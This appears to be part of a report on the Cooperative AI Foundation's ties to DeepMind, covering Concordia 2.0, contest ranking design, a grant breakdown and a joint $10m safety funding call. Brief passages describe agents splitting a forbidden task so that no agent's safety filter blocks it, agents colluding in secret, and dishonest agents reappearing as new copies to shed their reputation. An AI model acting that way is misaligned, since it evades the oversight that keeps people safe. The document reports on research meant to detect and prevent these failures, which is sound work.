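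The Foundation has tested newer models with a different set of games, CoopEval. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, published in September 2026, it reported that recent models consistently chose the selfish option in social dilemmas played only once, with or without extended reasoning. This does not show that they lack the skills tested in 2024. The selfish option is the best move for the individual player in a one-off dilemma, so a newer model might understand the game perfectly and be much more persuasive than Gemma 2, yet be no more willing to cooperate.

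DeepMind released Concordia 2.0 on 4 July 2025, and the Foundation announced it on its blog that August. The main change, explained in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), is that researchers can now build the game master from interchangeable components, just as they build the agents. They can give it strict rules for a contest or more freedom for storytelling. They can also choose whether agents act in turn or at the same time, and save a simulation to resume later.

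Vezhnevets and colleagues, who all worked at DeepMind, cite the 2024 contest as an example of using Concordia for evaluation. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, a researcher can replace its planning component and run the same test again. This helps locate a fault in the agent's design, but separating the effects of the design from those of the language model still requires running the agent on several models. DeepMind has continued to develop Concordia, and version 2.4.0 came out in March 2026.

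### Contests without spite

In July 2026 the Foundation published *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a proposal by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld for changing how such contests rank their entries. He points out that when competitors play each other for places in a ranking, one can gain by harming another. An agent might even give up a little of its own return to inflict a large loss on a rival. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entries into two groups. Each entry plays only against the other group, but the organisers rank it only within its own, so it gains nothing by harming its opponents.

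Oesterheld's system would not have fixed the flaw in the 2023 contest, where the focal agents played against the organisers' background agents, which were not competing for a place. Excluding the outsider raised the focal agents' own returns, and it would still benefit them under this system. To fix the flaw, the score would also need to count what happens to the background agents.

The proposal fits the 2024 final much better, because the finalists played against the same agents they were trying to outrank. Oesterheld notes that the incentive for spite is stronger with fewer competitors, and this final had only six. There is no evidence that any finalist acted spitefully, and the designers had submitted their agents before they knew which rivals they would face. Splitting the final would have removed the incentive, but each agent would have met three opponents instead of five, and the two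 group winners would have earned their places against different opponents.

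## Grants and the joint research fund

Research grants are the Foundation's largest expense, but very little of the money has gone to work on DeepMind's software. Of the 17 grants the Foundation had published details of by July 2025, one paid for the 2023 Melting Pot contest and another was more loosely connected to Melting Pot. DeepMind took on a new role with the joint fund of June 2026.

### How a Foundation grant works

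The Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* call was open to researchers anywhere in the world. Applicants did not need a doctorate or a university post, though either could strengthen an application. Projects could last up to two years. Grants started at £10,000 and had no maximum, but the Foundation regularly rejected proposals whose cost was out of proportion to their likely effect. Its earlier grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. Grants covered research staff, computing, travel and publication, plus up to 10% for an institution's overheads. Early-career researchers could apply separately for up to £100,000 over 12 months, and the Foundation judged those applications partly on how much the grant would help the applicant's career.

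A proposal had to address a cooperation problem involving AI, typically among several AI agents, or among several people and at least one agent. The Foundation was much less interested in agents that share the same goal, because it believed the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives. It generally excluded work on aligning one agent with one person. It also preferred projects that could benefit people on a very large scale, and cited coordination between self-driving cars as an example of a narrower application. The lane-changing problem from the 2020 paper would therefore have been a weak candidate.

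Applicants first sent a proposal of up to two pages, with an estimate of the project's cost and length. Internal and external reviewers helped the Foundation choose a small number to develop into full proposals. The chosen applicants received detailed feedback and could revise their plans before the final decision. The threshold for trustees' approval in the 2024 accounts was £50,000, so a grant of median size needed their approval. The Foundation does not tell applicants who reviewed their proposals, so outsiders cannot work out how often DeepMind researchers were reviewers.

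The Foundation's own advisers and contractors could apply too. It said that external reviewers would play an important role in assessing their applications.

### Where the grants went

Only one listed grant clearly paid for work on DeepMind's software. The grant, "A Cooperative AI Contest with Melting Pot", provided $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT for 2023–2024. It supported the NeurIPS contest, for which the organisers created new Melting Pot content.

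The other connection is "Scaling Opponent Shaping", a grant of £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London in 2023. Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly to influence what other agents learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent might reward cooperation and punish betrayal so that its partner learns to cooperate. The Foundation says that "related but independent work" rebuilt some Melting Pot scenarios to need less computing power. That wording suggests that the grant did not fund the rebuilding, which would make its connection to Melting Pot indirect.

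The Foundation's descriptions of the other 15 grants mention neither Melting Pot nor Concordia, although researchers may have used one of them in papers that came out of the grants. The 17 grants are in four currencies:

| Currency | Grants | Total | Connected with Melting Pot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | 11 | $3,086,800 | $134,175 (MIT) | 4.3% |
| Pounds | 3 | £250,714 | £10,000 (University College London) | 4.0% |
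| Euros | 1 | €172,000 | None | 0% |
| Swedish kronor | 2 | 1,012,830 kr | None | 0% |

The two grants come to about 4% of a total of $3.7 million, at rough rates of $1.27 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro and 10 cents to the krona. The share was higher in 2023, when the Foundation paid MIT £110,044, or 6% of that year's grants.

These totals leave out four grants that the Foundation had made but not yet published as of July 2025. They also exclude its PhD fellowships, which began with the 2025 intake. The fellowships accounted for £278,142, or 27%, of grant spending in 2024. The Foundation chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants and gave eight of the fellows full funding.

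Several grants with no stated link to DeepMind's software were much larger than the contest grant. The Foundation gave $500,000 for 2021–2025 to Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, which develops game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, for advanced AI agents. The Foundation announced this as its first major grant and said that its founding donor would give the lab another $3 million. It also gave £166,370 to Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford for 2021–2023, which let the lab hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. A Stanford team received $500,000 from the Foundation to study how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another.

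No listed grant went to DeepMind itself. The grant with the closest link to DeepMind is $450,000 to Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley for 2023–2025, to study how language models negotiate, deceive and understand other agents. The Foundation also lists a DeepMind post for Jaques, but the money went to the universities. The 2023 accounts show payments of £176,713 each to Washington and the University of California, which together match the grant at that year's exchange rate. The larger payment to Washington in 2024 matches a different grant, $293,574 to Max Kleiman-Weiner.

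Jaques, Conitzer and Foerster are advisers to the Foundation. The grants to Jaques and Conitzer make up 31% of the listed dollars, a larger share than anything connected with DeepMind's software. But they may have won the money before they became advisers. All three grants had begun by 2023, and in its accounts for that year the Foundation still expected some senior researchers to become official advisers in 2024. The field is also so small that the Foundation would struggle to find expert advisers who never need research funding.

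DeepMind can still benefit from grants to other institutions. Melting Pot is open-source, so DeepMind can add outsiders' work to its own version, as it did with the contest's scenarios. A version that needs less computing power also lets more researchers use DeepMind's test. But other laboratories can download the same improvements for free, so such a grant gives DeepMind little that its competitors cannot get.

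### The joint call

On 11 June 2026, the Foundation, DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited research proposals for up to $10 million in funding, with support from Google.org. The Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes Schmidt Sciences as a philanthropic organisation that funds unconventional research, and Google.org as Google's charitable arm.

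The call concerns AI agents that act for different people or organisations. A shopper's agent might haggle with a retailer's agent, for instance, while a bank's agent decides whether to approve the payment. No single owner controls all three, so a safeguard that depends on one company supervising every agent would not work. The funders asked for research in four areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic simulated settings, such as virtual marketplaces, in which researchers can safely compare methods.
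- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents gain abilities, become unstable or fail.
- **Agent infrastructure:** whether systems for identity, reputation and commitment withstand attack.
- **Oversight and control:** how to monitor large groups of agents and limit the harm they do.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in the first tier or between $300,000 and $1 million in the second, for projects lasting one to two years. Universities and nonprofits in any country could lead a project, and independent researchers could apply if a nonprofit would manage the award. Companies could take part only as partners, so DeepMind could not lead a project. Applications closed on 8 August.

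The Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists criteria for selecting proposals, including fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost. Applicants must also demonstrate "philanthropic fit" by showing why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Like the Foundation's neglectedness test, this should count against research that DeepMind would do anyway.

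Schmidt Sciences manages the call, but all the funders consider applications. The funder that pays for a project can add its own terms, so applicants do not know in advance exactly which terms they will get. Schmidt Sciences limits overheads to 10% of a project's cost, usually pays one year at a time depending on progress, and does not normally claim ownership of what researchers produce.

Schmidt Sciences' call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is narrower than the Foundation's own grant programme. It excludes work whose main aim is to help people cooperate, which would have ruled out the Foundation's $213,707 grant to Harvard for AI support in humanitarian negotiations. It also excludes purely conceptual or policy research, which probably rules out studies like the one the Foundation funded at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how interacting AI agents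 might threaten international security.

The funders also excluded research that mainly makes agents more capable, even at cooperating, without a clear safety purpose. This is a strict version of the Foundation's principle of differential progress. Researchers who train one agent to cooperate better also have to test what happens across a whole system of agents.

The call also excludes work on unequal access to powerful agents and the concentration of power, which the funders call a distinct agenda. A critic might see this exclusion as benefiting Google, which owns some of the most powerful agents. That suspicion is less convincing because the funders also ask for ways to detect secret collusion between agents and trace failures to particular agents, and such research could easily expose faults in Google's products.

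The call does little to promote DeepMind's existing test software. The funders want studies of agents based on the most capable models, with realistic tools and lasting memory, and they exclude "toy systems". A study using only Melting Pot's game worlds would almost certainly not qualify. Concordia is a better fit because its agents already use language models and store memories, but researchers would still need to use leading models and make its simulated worlds much more realistic.

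### The papers behind the call

The funders named three papers as inspiration, one each from DeepMind, ARIA and the Foundation. DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It considers a network of specialised systems instead of the single system people often imagine. None of them is an AGI, but their different tools, data, memory and resources allow them to achieve together what an AGI could.

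Suppose one agent is good at finding flaws in software, a second writes code, and a third has a budget for renting computers. Each might pass a safety test because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack alone, but the three together might be able to. DeepMind said in its announcement of the call that most safety evaluations test models in isolation.

The argument depends on whether networks of agents gain dangerous abilities that their members lack or only do the same things faster, which the call leaves open. Its funders want researchers to find out how a group's abilities change with its size, its mix of agents and the connections between them, and whether new abilities appear suddenly. They also want better definitions of a "collective agent", a group that behaves as if it had its own goals. Some existing definitions require far more observations and experiments than researchers could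 carry out, and others are hard to apply to real systems.

The Foundation published the report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" in February 2025. The Foundation wanted a broad reference work that would explain to researchers and policymakers how multi-agent risks differ from the better-studied problems of single agents. The report covers conflict and collusion between agents, unstable chain reactions, groups that act like a single agent, and security weaknesses that arise from connections between agents.

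Some of these dangers do not require a network as capable as an AGI. Two simple pricing agents could harm customers by keeping prices high, even if neither could do anything else. The Foundation would therefore still have reason to study groups of agents if DeepMind's scenario proved wrong. The two papers overlap most on groups that act like a single agent. In the research agenda's example, agents divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces so that no individual agent's safety filter blocks it.

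ARIA's thesis for its Scaling Trust programme is more optimistic. It proposes systems that would let agents make secure contracts with each other without an intermediary. This develops the idea of commitment from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which the call also cites. But according to the research agenda, agents are harder to hold to a promise because they can be copied, modified or deleted. A dishonest agent could escape its reputation by returning as a new copy under another name.

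DeepMind's influence on the call therefore includes its ideas as well as whatever it contributes in money.

### Contributions and awards

None of the partners appears to have published what it is contributing. When DeepMind and the Foundation announced the call, both stated only the $10 million maximum. Google.org offers nonprofits both money and technical help, so its "support" could be either or both. Google's combined share, through DeepMind and Google.org, could be anything from a small part of the fund to most of it.

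The Foundation is unlikely to be paying for most of the $10 million joint research fund. At the end of 2024 it had reserves of £2.72 million (about $3.4 million), and its main donor was giving it around $3 million a year. Without a large new donation, it could hardly have provided more than $5 million while continuing its own grants.

The awards do not appear to be public either. The funders expected to notify applicants in autumn 2026, but the Foundation had not posted about winners on its blog by 26 October. The $10 million is an upper limit. If the funders spend all of it, they will make at least ten awards, or at least 34 if every project is in the smaller tier.

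Even a small contribution to the joint fund would probably be a big increase in DeepMind's financial support for projects with the Foundation. One per cent of the fund would be $100,000, three times the value of the computing support that the Foundation credited to DeepMind for the 2024 contest.

DeepMind also has more say over other people's research in the joint call than it had in the contests, where it helped design a test that anyone could enter. In the call, it helps choose which researchers get money to pursue their own ideas, including ideas about the dangers of products like DeepMind's. The other funders offer some protection, because the terms appear to allow one of them to pay for a project alone. Schmidt Sciences, ARIA or the Foundation could then support a study that DeepMind did not want to fund, although the published terms do not cover whether one partner can block another's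 choice.
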